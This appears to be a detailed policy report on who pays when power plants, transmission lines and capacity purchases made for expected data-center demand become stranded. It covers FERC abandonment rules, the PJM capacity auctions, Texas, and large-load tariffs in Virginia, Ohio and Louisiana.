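### The federal rule for abandoned transmission lines

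FERC has usually split the prudent costs of cancelled projects equally between customers and shareholders. In 2006, after Congress told it to encourage investment in transmission, FERC began offering developers better terms, which they can request before building. If the line is later cancelled for reasons beyond the developer's control, a developer with this protection can file to recover all of its prudent costs from customers.

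PJM cancelled the PATH transmission line in 2012 after demand fell. American Electric Power and Allegheny Energy had planned to run it 275 miles from West Virginia to Maryland. When they asked to recover the roughly $121 million they had not yet collected, FERC found that they had abandoned the line for reasons beyond their control, and it restated this finding in a later order (FERC, 2020).

Customers had paid about $250 million by the time the case closed in December 2023, according to *Commissioner Christie's Concurrence*. Mark Christie, then a FERC commissioner, pointed out that no state had ever found the line necessary and that the developers had never begun construction. The total was so much higher than $121 million because customers had been paying since 2008 and because FERC had granted the developers several other incentives. The developers could add money to the rate base as they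 spent it, years before a line could carry power. They also earned an extra 1.5 percentage points of return on shareholders' money for the project's risks and 0.5 points for belonging to PJM.

Customers got a small amount of their money back. In 2017 FERC cut the PATH developers' return on equity from 10.4 to 8.11 percent for the period after abandonment, reasoning that a company recovering the costs of an abandoned project faces less risk. On review in 2020, it upheld that reasoning but reopened the question of the exact figure, according to Troutman Energy Report's *On Rehearing, FERC Authorizes PATH Project to Recover Abandoned Plant Costs* (2020). A federal appeals court also made the developers refund $6 million they had spent to influence public officials, according to RTO Insider's *Potomac-Appalachian Transmission Highline (PATH)*.

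The rule has a reasonable purpose. A developer cannot make a state approve a route or stop PJM from changing its forecast, and without protection it might demand a higher return or refuse to build. Protection also removes a reason to continue with an unneeded line. Customers paid $250 million and got no line, but that was still cheaper than paying for a $2 billion line they did not need. Giving a developer both the protection and an extra return for risk is harder to defend, because customers then pay twice for some of the same risk.

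FERC has kept granting the protection. On the day it closed the PATH case, it also covered $785 million of projects by Exelon utilities, Utility Dive reported. PJM needed those projects because a coal plant in Maryland was closing. In 2025 FERC gave the protection to Valley Link, a new set of lines in PJM's region. Christie objected, citing PATH, in *Chairman Christie's Dissent in Part and Concurrence in Part*. Most claims are much smaller. In December 2024 Potomac Edison sought $2.45 million, in its *Request for Order Authorizing Recovery of Abandoned Plant Costs*, for work on rebuilding its part of a line between Maryland and Virginia.

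### How the type of owner changes who pays

| Owner | Who pays first | Who pays if the loss is too large |
|---|---|---|
| Investor-owned utility | Customers, shareholders or both, as regulators decide | Lenders, in a bankruptcy |
| Merchant generator | Shareholders | Lenders |
| City utility | Customers, through higher rates | Bondholders, and sometimes the city's taxpayers |
| Cooperative | Members, through higher rates | Lenders, often including the federal government |

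Customers are least likely to pay for an unneeded plant when a merchant generator owns it, as the bankruptcies after 2001 showed. Mike Jacobs, an analyst at the advocacy group Union of Concerned Scientists, makes this case for Texas in *As Seen in State of the Union* (Jacobs, 2026). The protection does not extend to transmission lines, which customers in Texas still pay for through regulated rates.

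A very large loss at a cooperative can affect people who are not members. Cajun Electric, a power cooperative in Louisiana, filed for bankruptcy in 1994 owing the federal government about $4 billion, partly for its 30 percent share of a nuclear reactor.

The Northern Virginia Electric Cooperative (NOVEC), which expects data centers to make up more than 95 percent of its sales by 2032, has about 184,000 customer accounts. If data centers left it with $100 million a year in unpaid costs, the average account would owe about $540 a year. For the same loss, neighboring Dominion's 2.8 million customers would owe about $36 each.

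NOVEC has so far avoided much of this risk. Because it buys its power wholesale, it can buy less if a data center closes. It has also made data centers pay more than $1.7 billion upfront for the substations and other equipment that serve only them, according to its *Future Ready*. If a data center closed, its substation would be useless, but members would not owe money on it.

The cooperative may take on more risk as it grows. NOVEC (2026) announced in July that it would seek bids for power supply, update its forecasts and ask the state to approve new terms for large customers. Unless data centers made a matching commitment, a long contract to buy power would commit members to future payments, much as an unfinished plant would. Dominion has reportedly held talks to buy NOVEC, and a sale would spread any future loss among many more customers.

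### What rating agencies and regulators said in 2025 and 2026

Rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. A lower rating raises a utility's interest costs, which customers usually pay. Early in the boom, the agencies mostly warned that data centers might not arrive. By 2026 they also worried that customers would not tolerate the cost of preparing for them.

The two largest outlook changes of the year went in opposite directions. In May, S&P raised its outlook for North American utilities from negative to stable and expected at least two steady years. In June, Fitch cut its outlook from neutral to deteriorating. Both listed heavy spending and rising bills as risks, according to Hale (2026), who covers power for S&P Global. Fitch gave more weight to politics. Household electricity prices had risen about 10 percent in a year, 36 states were about to elect governors, and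 a Pennsylvania utility had withdrawn a request to raise rates by $510 million, as Utility Dive (2026) reported.

A utility may have the legal right to recover a prudent investment in a plant that is no longer needed, but a commission facing angry customers can stretch the recovery over more years, withhold the return or find fault with some of the spending. Commissions did all three in the 1980s. The risk to shareholders is therefore probably greatest when bills are already rising for other reasons.

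The agencies were more worried about utilities without shareholders. S&P's *U.S. Public Power And Electric Cooperative 2026 Outlook* (2025) was negative because rising costs could make it hard for these utilities to use their authority to set their own rates. According to Fitch Ratings' *US Public Power Planning Key to Absorbing Data Center Load Growth* (2026), data centers had doubled revenue at a few smaller utilities and supplied more than 30 percent of it at others. Fitch considered building new power plants the riskiest way to serve data centers, since the utility would have to borrow heavily and might be left with stranded assets. Fitch said these utilities had managed the risk successfully so far by keeping data centers' power costs separate and having them pay for equipment.

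In August 2026, Virginia's State Corporation Commission ruled that data centers must pay for the new high-voltage lines they need (Williams, 2026, *Virginia Data Centers Must Pay for New Transmission Infrastructure*). Julien Dumoulin-Smith, an analyst at Jefferies, told a July conference that the industry had not yet worked out how to charge data centers adequately for transmission, although data centers were clearly willing to pay more than their share.

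Utilities have mixed feelings about such payments. A utility earns no return on equipment its customers have paid for, analysts at the rating agency Morningstar DBRS noted, according to Utility Dive. The arrangement that best protects other customers from a stranded cost therefore also removes the utility's profit on that equipment.

### Whether growth lowers everyone's bills

Utilities argue that data centers help other customers by sharing fixed costs, such as those of plants and wires, which stay the same however much electricity people use. Whether they do depends mainly on how much spare capacity the utility has. Suppose a utility's power plants cost $500 million a year and serve 5 GW of demand, which is $100 per kilowatt. If a 1 GW data center arrives and existing plants can serve it, the cost falls to $83 per kilowatt. If the utility has to build a $2.4 billion gas plant instead, the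 new plant adds $260 million in its first year, and the cost rises to $127 per kilowatt. If the data center then leaves and nobody buys the spare capacity, the remaining customers pay $152 per kilowatt.

The best-known evidence for the utilities' case comes from researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consultancy Brattle, who studied electricity prices from 2019 to 2024. Their results suggest that utilities had spare capacity in those years, so new large customers helped cover the fixed costs and held prices down. Newspapers took this to mean that fears that data centers would raise household bills were unfounded.

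Klaus and MacCarthy accept that the finding may be right about the past but reject it as a forecast. Technology companies' spending on data centers grew tenfold in the three years to 2025, and utilities cannot serve the planned sites from spare capacity. Ryan Hledik, who co-wrote the study, agreed in a television interview that utilities were running short of capacity and that the cost of adding more could raise other customers' rates. He also said utilities were adopting separate rates for data centers to prevent this.

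Comparisons between states have other weaknesses. Large customers tend to choose places where power is cheap, so low prices may cause growth as well as result from it. A data center also pays less per unit than a household, which can pull down a state's average price without lowering anyone's bill. In 2024, customers' rates did not yet include the cost of most of the plants that utilities had ordered for data centers.

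Evidence since then is mixed. NOVEC says its household bills have risen less since 2015 than those of any other Virginia utility, while its data center accounts grew from 14 to nearly 100. But it made the data centers pay for their own substations, so its experience is better evidence about charging them directly than about growth alone. *Virginia data center boom pushes Dominion deeper into costly power market* (McLaughlin, 2026) reports that Dominion's fuel costs in Virginia rose by nearly 90 percent in five years as demand from data centers made it more dependent on the wholesale market. Sharing fixed costs among more customers does not reduce that part of the bill.

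Fitch expects any savings from sharing fixed costs to come only over time, and says they may not offset the rise in bills while utilities are building. A data center that closes early may have helped raise bills without staying long enough to lower them.

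## How capacity markets charge customers for forecast demand

Customers in PJM's region pay for merchant generators' plants partly through the capacity market, and no state commission decides how much of the plants' cost they must repay. The capacity price depends on PJM's demand forecast, so if the forecast includes data centers that never open, everyone else still pays the higher price.

### How PJM's auction works

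In July 2026 PJM held its auction for the year from June 2028 to May 2029. According to PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026), it went as follows:

1. PJM forecast the year's peak demand at about 166,000 MW, including data centers that utilities expected to connect by then.
2. It multiplied the forecast by 0.9401 to find how much capacity it needed, 156,013 MW. This includes a safety margin. It is still lower than the forecast because PJM counts each plant at less than full output, depending on how reliably it should run in the tightest hours.
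3. PJM drew a demand curve, which sets the price it will pay for each quantity. The price is high when capacity falls short of the need and drops to zero when there is a large surplus.
4. Utilities that supply their own customers committed 10,864 MW outside the auction. Other owners offered 139,595 MW, each naming the lowest price it would accept.
5. PJM accepted the cheapest offers first. It bought 138,318 MW and will pay every seller the same price, $325 per megawatt-day, which was the most the rules allowed.
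6. From June 2028, PJM will charge the companies that sell electricity to customers, known as load-serving entities, and they will pass the cost on.

At a capacity price of $325 per megawatt-day, a household that draws 3 kilowatts in the peak hours costs its supplier about $356 a year. At the 2024–25 price, it cost $32. Some customers are largely shielded from the difference because their utility, such as Dominion, pays the capacity price on their behalf but also receives it for the plants it owns, so much of the cost cancels out.

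PJM normally holds the auction more than three years before the year it covers, but it has fallen behind schedule and held the July 2026 auction only about 23 months ahead. The Maidsville gas plant in West Virginia will take more than six years from plan to first power, so a high price in that auction cannot bring a new gas plant into service in time.

### Why a small change in demand moves the price so far

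Because few new plants can open in time, the supply in each auction is nearly fixed. In July 2026, PJM accepted 99 percent of the capacity offered, and only 525 MW came from new plants or upgrades to existing ones. When the demand forecast rises, the price goes up but PJM gets little extra capacity.

Suppose that plant owners offer 140,000 MW whatever the price, that the demand curve sets a price of $300 per megawatt-day for that quantity, and that the price changes by $75 for every 1,000 MW of surplus or shortage. If PJM raises its capacity requirement by 1,000 MW to cover a new data center campus, the same 140,000 MW now costs $375 per megawatt-day. A 0.7 percent rise in demand has raised the price by 25 percent and the year's bill from $15.3 billion to $19.2 billion. The campus's own capacity would cost $137 million, so other customers would pay nearly all of the $3.8 billion increase,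 which would go to the same plants as before.

Actual auction prices have moved even more sharply. Between the auctions for 2024–25 and 2025–26, the region's reserve margin (its capacity above peak demand) fell from 20.4 to 18.5 percent, and the price rose from $28.92 to $269.92 per megawatt-day. Demand growth was only one cause. PJM had also changed how it counts each plant's capacity, and Dominion had returned to the auction.

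| Year of service | Auction held | Price per MW-day | PJM's estimate without a cap | Total | Part the market monitor attributes to data centers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024–25 | December 2022 | $28.92 | No cap applied | $2.2 billion | No estimate |
| 2025–26 | July 2024 | $269.92 | No cap applied | $14.7 billion | $9.3 billion (63%) |
| 2026–27 | July 2025 | $329.17 (cap) | $388.57 | $16.1 billion | $7.3 billion (45%) |
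| 2027–28 | December 2025 | $333.44 (cap) | $529.80 | $16.4 billion | $6.5 billion (40%) |
| 2028–29 | July 2026 | $325.00 (cap) | $554.72 | $16.4 billion | $6.3 billion (38%) |

After the price jumped in 2024, PJM agreed with the region's governors and federal regulators on a cap and a floor for the next four auctions. The cap is $256.75 per megawatt-day of a plant's full output. PJM converts this into a price for the part of that output it counts as capacity, and the conversion changes slightly from year to year. The price therefore went from $329 to $333 to $325 while the underlying cap stayed the same, so the 2.5 percent drop in July 2026 does not indicate weaker demand.

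PJM estimates that without the cap, the July 2026 auction would have cost $13.3 billion more, for a total of $29.7 billion, and would have bought only 77 MW of extra capacity. On those figures the cap was a bargain, but PJM based them on the offers that owners actually made, and owners might have offered differently without a cap. PJM also warns that a cap can reduce investment, which would not show up until later auctions.

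High prices have so far attracted little new supply. State of New Jersey's *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026) attributes investors' reluctance to uncertain data center growth and PJM's repeated reforms. The auction also sets a price for only one year, while a gas plant developer needs 30 years of income. Howland's *PJM capacity prices hit price cap, reserve shortfall grows* (2026) quotes Julia Hoos of the consultancy Aurora Energy warning of "an intervention doom loop."

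### How much the market monitor attributes to data centers

Monitoring Analytics, PJM's independent market monitor, estimates how much data centers add to the cost of capacity auctions. It keeps the offers from the actual auction, removes data centers from the demand forecast, and recalculates the cost. For 2026–27, the cost without data centers was about $8.8 billion, compared with $16.1 billion in the actual auction. The $7.3 billion difference is 45 percent of the actual cost, and the monitor describes it as an 82 percent increase over the cost without data centers.

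The monitor attributes $29.4 billion of the $63.6 billion total over the last four auctions, or 46 percent, to data centers (Howland, 2026, *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs*). Most of this money is for data centers that did not exist when PJM held the auctions. Utility Dive reported that about $6.2 billion of the $6.5 billion for 2027–28 relates to sites that developers had not yet built.

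Data centers' share of the bill has fallen with each auction, probably because the cap limits the bill and therefore the difference between it and the monitor's estimate of costs without data centers. The monitor estimates that the July 2026 auction would have cost $10.1 billion without them. If the uncapped total of $29.7 billion is right, data centers would have accounted for about two-thirds of it.

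According to the American Public Power Association, the monitor has said that tight supply and high prices are "almost entirely" the result of data centers. Its calculation supports the narrower claim that the price would have been much lower without them. When supply is this tight, removing any other group of customers with the same demand would also have cut the price.

In *$12B of US ratepayers' money wasted on a modeling mistake*, Boswall, Knuhtsen and Ontiveros (2026) of SemiAnalysis estimate that errors in the model PJM uses to set its reserves cost the region's residents $12 billion between 2025 and 2027. SemiAnalysis sells data on energy and data centers, and readers cannot easily check its reconstruction of PJM's model. Its estimate and the monitor's can both be roughly right, because each calculation removes one cause and leaves the other in place. For the same reason, their totals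 should not be added together.

### What happens when the data centers do not arrive

PJM held the July 2026 auction almost three months before investors began selling AI shares. If the sell-off leads developers to cancel data centers, customers will still pay $325 until May 2029. PJM divides the cost among areas broadly according to their forecast peaks, and suppliers within each area share it according to their customers' use in the peak hours of the previous summer. A data center that was never built used no power, so other customers in its area cover its share. The Maryland Office of People's Counsel made this objection in October 2025, when it warned PJM that including the utilities' requests in the forecast would impose massive costs on customers.

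In January 2026, weeks after the auction for 2027–28, PJM cut its forecast of peak demand for the summer of 2027 by about 4 GW, Utility Dive reported. The auction price did not change. Even with the lower forecast, the region would have been about 2.6 GW short of its target, so the auction would probably have reached the price cap anyway, and the mistake may have cost customers very little.

Between the main auction and the year of service, PJM can hold smaller incremental auctions. PJM can use them to resell capacity it no longer needs if the forecast falls far enough, and an owner whose plant will not be ready can use them to buy a replacement. If PJM bought 2,000 MW too much at $325 per MW-day and resold it at $50, customers would recover $37 million of the $237 million cost for the year. They would recover nothing on the rest of the capacity, even though the faulty forecast had raised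 its price too.

PJM has no surplus to resell for 2028–29 because its main auction ended 6,831 MW short of its target. If developers cancel 4 GW of data centers, the shortage will shrink and the grid will be safer, but customers' bills will stay about the same.

The forecast for the next main auction would be lower, and the price might be too. PJM's capacity price fell from $164.77 per MW-day for 2018–19 to $28.92 for 2024–25, while the region had reserves of about 20 percent or more. At $325, a plant that PJM counts as 1,000 MW earns $119 million a year from the auction. At $28.92, it would earn $11 million. A merchant generator that built the plant expecting the higher price would bear the $108 million difference each year. If a regulated utility owned the plant, its customers would lose income that offset the plant's cost.

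Those low prices could let customers who buy from the market recover some of what they had overpaid. But low prices also encourage owners to close plants, so customers might pay again later. Generating capacity within PJM's region was 12.6 GW lower in the auction for 2025–26 than in the one for 2021–22, which contributed to the shortage that followed.

The price floor would delay such a fall. For the year to May 2030, the price must be between $181.91 and $337.83 (Liu, 2026, *PJM capacity auction opens December 9*). If PJM buys about as much capacity as it did in July, customers will owe at least $9 billion for that year, even if every planned data center disappears from the forecast.

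### Buying long-term capacity for data centers

PJM's existing rules require a special backstop auction if three main auctions in a row leave reserves more than one percentage point below target. Two had done so by July 2026, and PJM's board decided not to wait for a third. The board also rejected a plan to let buyers sign up voluntarily because it doubted that they would buy enough (PJM, 2026).

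PJM asked federal regulators on July 31 to approve a one-time purchase of about 6,800 MW of new capacity on contracts of up to 15 years. PJM would pay an average of up to $555 per megawatt-day, according to PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Files Amended Reliability Backstop Proposal* (2026). At that price, 6,800 MW would cost $1.4 billion a year, or about $21 billion over 15 years.

This capacity is expensive, but only the new plants would receive the higher price. Letting the main auction rise to about the same level would have cost an extra $13.3 billion in one year, nearly all of it for plants that already exist. The disadvantage for customers is that a 15-year contract commits them for much longer than the main auction, which commits them for one year at a time. If data centers closed five years into the contract, somebody would still owe ten years of payments, while the owner of the new plant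 would lose nothing.

Regulators therefore focused on who would pay. On September 29, FERC largely accepted the plan but suspended it for five months to settle the division of costs and other questions. PJM's amended version, filed on October 29, would charge load-serving entities based on the growth in large customers' demand in their areas from the actual peak in summer 2026 to the forecast for 2028–29. These companies would have to post credit and would still owe their share if they left PJM.

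A load-serving entity is usually a utility or retail supplier, not the data center. Power Magazine reported that state regulators would decide how to divide the entity's charges among retail customers. A state could charge data centers the full amount, but households would pay part of it if the state spread the cost evenly.

If FERC approves the amended plan, PJM will accept bids in March 2027 and announce results on May 10. It will also recalculate how much to buy. If it needs only the 630 MW that analysts at Jefferies suggested, the maximum cost would fall to $128 million a year, or $1.9 billion over 15 years. The main risk to customers would then come from the yearly auctions.

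PJM also had a plan to keep speculative data centers from affecting the price that everyone else paid. Starting with the auction for 2029–30, it wanted to leave out any new large customer that did not bring its own new capacity, PJM (2026) told Maryland's consumer advocate in September. PJM could have curtailed such customers in a shortage. In early October the Department of Energy urged PJM to make large new users pay for the generation and infrastructure they need (*Energy Department Supports FERC’s Call for PJM to Protect Ratepayers*, 2026). But FERC rejected most of PJM's plan that month because it intruded on the states' authority and appeared discriminatory, according to Howland's *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan* (2026).

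New data centers therefore remained in the forecast for the December 2026 auction. PJM had posted the main figures for that auction on August 31, five weeks before the sell-off began. On November 27, consumer advocates from Delaware, Illinois, Maryland, Ohio and Pennsylvania asked FERC to postpone the auction. Focal News' *Maryland, Four Other States Urge FERC to Delay PJM Capacity Auction* (2026) reports that PJM wanted to go ahead, citing the price cap and the disruption a delay would cause. Liu reported that FERC had not ruled by December 7, and bidding was due to open on December 9.

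The price cap and floor limit how much a delay could save customers. On the quantity PJM bought in July, the difference between them is about $7.9 billion a year. Customers would save that much only if removing data centers turned the shortage into a surplus large enough to push the price down to the floor. If the region remained well short, the price would stay at the cap and customers would save nothing.

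### How Texas leaves more of the risk with investors

The main Texas grid, run by ERCOT, has no capacity market. Generators earn money mainly by selling electricity, and the wholesale price can rise to $5,000 per megawatt-hour when supply is scarce. A 1,000 MW plant that sells at that price for 24 hours in a year takes in $120 million, about as much as a similar plant in PJM earns from a year of capacity payments at $325 per megawatt-day.

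A developer who believes the forecasts for data centers can build a plant in the hope of many high-priced hours. If the data centers don't come, those hours become rare, and the developer and its lenders bear the loss. Customers don't pay for the mistaken forecast and may benefit from the surplus power, but they are more exposed to a shortage. During the winter storm of February 2021, the price stayed at its limit, then $9,000, for more than three days, and many customers are still repaying bonds that covered part of the cost.

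Texas has also moved some of the risk to taxpayers. In 2023 voters approved a state fund that lends developers up to 60 percent of the cost of new gas plants at 3 percent interest. If a borrower goes bankrupt because its plant is not needed, the state could lose part of what it lent.

Transmission is the exception, since customers across the grid still share its cost. Texas divides most of this cost according to demand in the peak quarter-hour of each month from June to September. A data center that predicts those peaks and cuts its use can avoid much of the charge, which then falls on other customers. In 2025 the legislature ordered regulators to review this method.

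In April of that year, Texas regulators chose 765-kilovolt lines to supply the Permian Basin's oil fields and planned data centers, at an estimated cost of almost $14 billion. If customers pay 10 percent of that cost each year and the grid's peak demand is 85 gigawatts, a household that draws 3 kilowatts at the peak would pay about $50 a year, even if the data centers were never built.

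## What data center contracts cover and what they leave to other customers

Before a utility builds a power plant or line for a data center, it can require the data center to promise payments. The data center then bears part of the risk that the plant or line won't be needed. Many state commissions set the terms of these promises in large-load tariffs, the published terms of service for very large customers. A utility can also negotiate a separate contract with one customer and keep most of its terms secret, as Entergy did with Meta in Louisiana.

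### The terms and the losses they cover

| Term | What the data center agrees to | Loss it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Contract length | Take service, or pay for it, for a set number of years | The customer leaves before it has repaid much of the cost |
| Minimum demand charge | Pay for a set share of its contracted capacity, used or not | The site runs below plan |
| Limits on reducing or transferring capacity | Give long notice, or find another customer to take over | The customer shrinks its contract when its business weakens |
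| Exit fee | Pay some or all of the remaining minimum charges on leaving | The site closes early |
| Collateral | Provide cash, a bank's letter of credit or another company's guarantee | The customer cannot pay what it owes |
| Upfront payment | Pay for substations and lines that serve only its own site | Equipment nobody else can use |

Each of these terms is weak without the others. Suppose a data center contracts for 500 MW with a minimum demand charge of 85 percent, then uses only 200 MW. It still pays for 425 MW. If it could cut its contract to 200 MW at will, the minimum would drop to 170 MW. If it could close the site without an exit fee, the payments would stop. And if the company that signed the contract has no money, the utility may recover only a few cents on the dollar of the exit fee in bankruptcy court.

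Collateral is meant for that last case. A letter of credit is a bank's promise to pay, so it holds even if the customer fails. A guarantee from a parent company costs the customer much less, but it depends on the parent's ability to pay.

### The terms in Virginia, Ohio and Louisiana

| | Dominion, Virginia | AEP Ohio | Entergy and Meta, Louisiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 14 years, including up to four years of rising demand | Eight years, plus up to four years of rising demand | 15 years, with up to three five-year extensions |
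| Minimum charge | 85% of contracted capacity for wires, 60% for generation | Up to 85%, for wires only | Meant to cover the plants' yearly cost; amounts not public |
| Exit | All remaining minimum charges | At least three years of minimum charges, after five years at full commitment | Termination fee; amount not public |
| Collateral | $1.5 million per MW, up to 70% less for strong credit | Half of the minimum charges, or a parent's guarantee, for customers with weaker credit | Parent's guarantee and credit insurance |
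| Reducing capacity | 20% free, another 30% if someone else takes it, each with 36 months' notice | Up to 25%, only by transfer to another data center | Not public |

The Virginia State Corporation Commission set the Dominion terms in its *Final Order* (2025) on the company's rates. From January 2027 they cover customers of 25 MW or more whose average use is at least 75 percent of their peak. A new customer cannot avoid the generation minimum by buying from a competing supplier, because Dominion has to plan power plants in case that customer returns. But customers that Dominion served before 2016 pay no minimum charges, and the contract length and collateral requirements apply only to customers that sign from 2027 on.

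A minimum charge protects other customers only if the rate itself is high enough. In 2024 Dominion earned a 6.28 percent return on its investment to serve the customers who will make up the new class, the lowest for any group except outdoor lighting. For the other large customers in their old class, the return was 20.75 percent. For transmission alone, the returns were 3.01 and 22.41 percent. Months before its August 2026 ruling on new high-voltage lines, the commission ordered Dominion to propose new ways of dividing these costs.

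AEP Ohio's tariff requires a data center to pay for a minimum share of its contracted capacity, which rises with the size of the contract to at most 85 percent. Under the Public Utilities Commission of Ohio's July 2025 order, which Walmart (2025) filed in a Florida rate case, the minimum is 15 MW, plus 85 percent of any capacity between 25 and 75 MW, plus all capacity above 75 MW, until the total reaches 85 percent of the contract. That comes to 60 percent for a 25 MW data center, 77 percent at 75 MW, and 85 percent from about 117 MW. If 85 percent of the customer's highest demand in the past 11 months is more, it pays for that instead. The term is 12 years only for a customer that takes four years to reach full demand, although the tariff is often summarized as an 85 percent minimum for 12 years.

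Amazon's data center company, Google, Microsoft and 11 other parties had proposed a rival settlement. Its terms would have applied to any customer above 50 MW, but only where AEP Ohio could prove that its grid was short of capacity, and customers could have transferred half of their capacity to others. The commission worried that such transfers would create an illegal market in grid capacity, and allowed transfers of only 25 percent, with no payment beyond costs. It also defended having a tariff for data centers alone, reasoning that a breakthrough in efficiency or a change in the market could affect all data centers at once, and that other industries in AEP Ohio's territory could not make up for the loss. News From The States reports that the commission later rejected another challenge to the tariff.

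AEP Ohio's customers buy their power from competing suppliers, so the tariff covers only the wires. Other customers were still exposed through the default rate, which AEP Ohio charges customers who have not chosen a supplier. If a few large data centers joined that rate, they could raise the price for everyone else on it. The commission has since kept the cost of supplying data centers separate, according to Athens Independent. The tariff also does not cover data centers that had already signed contracts, unless they expand by more than 25 MW. New demand under those contracts in central Ohio will reach about 4 GW by 2030, according to the order.

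Louisiana's regulators approved Entergy's first three gas plants for Meta by four votes to one, according to the Louisiana Public Service Commission's *Minutes from August 20, 2025 Open Session* (2025). Entergy Louisiana's *Joint Motion for Approval of Settlement Pursuant to Rule 57* (2025) sets out the terms. The commission approved the plants but not Meta's contract, which Entergy had filed only to justify them. Meta pays directly for the substations and lines that serve its campus. The plants are part of the whole system, and the costs of the plants and a new 60-mile transmission line can be added to general rates once they are in service. Meta's payments count as an offset to those costs.

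Entergy will set aside some of Meta's payments to cover these costs later. If that money runs out, the settlement lets Entergy ask the commission for permission to recover the full shortfall from customers. If Meta terminates early, Entergy must try to get the most value from the spare capacity and must ask the commission how to use the termination fee.

In March 2026 Entergy announced seven more gas plants, with more than 5.2 GW of capacity, and about 240 miles of transmission lines, all "paid for by Meta." The company expects the second agreement to save other customers about $2 billion over 20 years, on top of $650 million from the first. Fortune (2026) reported that the ten plants would raise the state's grid capacity by more than 30 percent.

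### Texas's 2025 law

Texas Senate Bill 6, enacted in June 2025, sets rules for new customers of 75 MW or more on the main Texas grid. They must pay at least $100,000 for a study of their request, show that they control the site, provide financial security, and disclose whether they have made similar requests elsewhere in the state. The disclosure probably matters more than the fee, because in the earlier example of a developer who applies to several utilities, filing 15 requests for one data center was still worthwhile with a $100,000 fee.

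The law does not set a minimum contract length or a minimum payment for generation. Texas has less need for these minimums because merchant generators build its power plants. The financial security matters most for the power lines.

### If the customer uses less

The 1 GW gas plant described earlier cost $230 million in its sixth year. If the data center stays but needs only 500 MW, it pays for 600 MW of generation under Dominion's terms, or $138 million. Dominion could sell the unused 500 MW of capacity for about $37 million at $200 per megawatt-day, leaving other customers to pay about $55 million.

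With 36 months' notice, the data center can also cut its contract by 20 percent at no cost. Its minimum would then drop from 600 to 480 MW, or from 60 to 48 percent of the original contract, and the gap would widen to about $83 million if the plant's yearly cost stayed the same.

In Ohio, a data center larger than about 117 MW pays at least 85 percent of its contracted wires cost, and it cannot reduce its contract unless another data center takes over the capacity. Entergy says Meta's minimum charges cover the full yearly cost of the plants. If so, other customers pay none of that cost while the contract lasts. Outsiders cannot check this, because the public version of the settlement leaves out the amounts.

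### If the contract ends on schedule

None of the three sets of terms covers this loss. After 14 years, Dominion would still have to recover $1.28 billion, or 53 percent, of the cost of a $2.4 billion gas plant with a 30-year life. AEP Ohio would still have to recover 70 percent or more of the cost of a transmission line that lasts 40 to 60 years. Dominion's minimum charges continue if the data center stays, but it has no obligation to stay.

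Larry Hand, an Entergy vice president, told BIZ Magazine that if Meta does not renew, the company will have "a gift paid for by Meta" to replace generators that will be old by 2041. The settlement partly supports him. Before Meta arrived, Entergy's resource plan included two combined-cycle plants and two smaller gas plants for 2041 to 2044, and the Meta plants could take their place. But a plant with half its cost still to recover is not a gift unless Meta has paid much more than the yearly cost. Hand's argument is also much stronger for the first three plants than for all ten. S&P Global's *Louisiana regulators approve new Entergy infrastructure for $10 bil Meta data center* (2025) puts each of those three at 754 MW.

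A commission could close most of this gap by requiring the customer to repay the plant's full cost during the contract. In the earlier 15-year example, this raised the customer's first-year bill by 31 percent.

### If the customer goes bankrupt

A company in bankruptcy can usually reject a contract it no longer wants. The utility then has to claim the minimum charges and exit fee alongside other creditors, and it can count on little except its collateral and any equipment the customer has already paid for.

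Under Dominion's terms, a 1 GW customer with weak credit posts $1.5 billion in collateral, and Dominion releases a fourteenth of it each year. If the customer fails after five years, about $960 million is left. The customer still owes generation charges with a present value of about $800 million, so the collateral would cover them and a little of the wires cost. If the customer had qualified for the full 70 percent reduction, only about $290 million of collateral would be left. In the worst of the earlier examples, where capacity prices fell as the customer failed, the plant's stranded cost was $1.8 billion. Other customers or shareholders would bear about $1.0 billion of that with full collateral and $1.5 billion with the reduced amount.

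The reduction in collateral goes to the customers least likely to fail, but it depends on their credit when the utility assesses it, and that credit could weaken during a 14-year contract. AEP Ohio has a sharper cutoff, requiring no collateral from a data center rated at least A- by S&P and A3 by Moody's. Any other data center must provide a guarantee from its parent company, or else cash or a letter of credit worth half its minimum charges. A customer that cancels during construction, or delays by more than 12 months, must also reimburse AEP Ohio for the full cost of the work.

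### Who signs the contract

The customer in a power contract is often a special-purpose company, which a developer or technology company creates to own a single project. This structure protects the owner's other businesses from the project's debts. But the special-purpose company may have no assets except the site and its lease, so if the tenant leaves, it has no income to pay the utility. An exit fee is therefore worth little unless a stronger company guarantees it.

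A hyperscaler can provide that guarantee easily. A neocloud usually cannot because its credit is weak. It would have to post cash or pay a bank for a letter of credit when, like CoreWeave, it already needs to borrow for construction. A developer often depends on its tenant or investors for support. Ohio's commission therefore allows a financial sponsor to provide the collateral, but only if the sponsor also signs the contract with AEP Ohio.

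In Louisiana, Laidley LLC, then a Meta subsidiary, signed the contract with Entergy. In October 2025, two months after regulators approved the plants, Meta (2025) announced that it was moving the campus into a joint venture. Funds run by the investment company Blue Owl Capital own 80 percent of the venture, and Meta owns 20 percent. The venture will spend about $27 billion on the campus and lease it back to Meta for an initial four years, with options to extend. Leases to hyperscalers typically last at least ten years, according to Bisnow.

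Meta's leases start in 2029, and it could leave after four years, in 2033, about eight years before the power contract ends. Entergy would still have its gas plants. Laidley would still owe Entergy the minimum charges for those eight years, but it would need a new tenant in order to pay them.

However, Meta has guaranteed the value of the campus for the first 16 years. If it left and the buildings had lost value, it might have to pay the joint venture up to about $28 billion, which gives it a strong reason to stay, especially in a slump. But the payment would go to the venture's investors, and Meta did not promise any of it to Entergy's customers in its announcement.

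Two advocacy groups asked the commission to investigate, arguing in Earthjustice's *Motion for Investigation of the New Financial Arrangement of Meta Platforms, LLC* (2026) that Meta was no longer Laidley's parent, so the parent's guarantee might not protect customers. They asked for a new, uncapped guarantee and a legal opinion on whether Entergy's claims rank ahead of those of the venture's investors. Entergy executives replied that the 15-year contract is irrevocable and backed by milestone payments and a parent guarantee, according to Business Report's *Regulators say Meta data center ownership shift doesn’t warrant investigation*. The commission declined to investigate, according to both that article and Reuters' *Louisiana utility regulator denies request for probe of Meta data center deal* (2026).

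The groups may be overstating the danger, because a parent company's guarantee is a separate contract that normally survives the sale of the subsidiary unless its terms end it. But the public cannot read this guarantee, and the request to remove a cap suggests that Meta's liability is limited. A commission could avoid this dispute by publishing the guarantee and requiring large customers to get its approval before changing owners.

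### Service that the utility can interrupt

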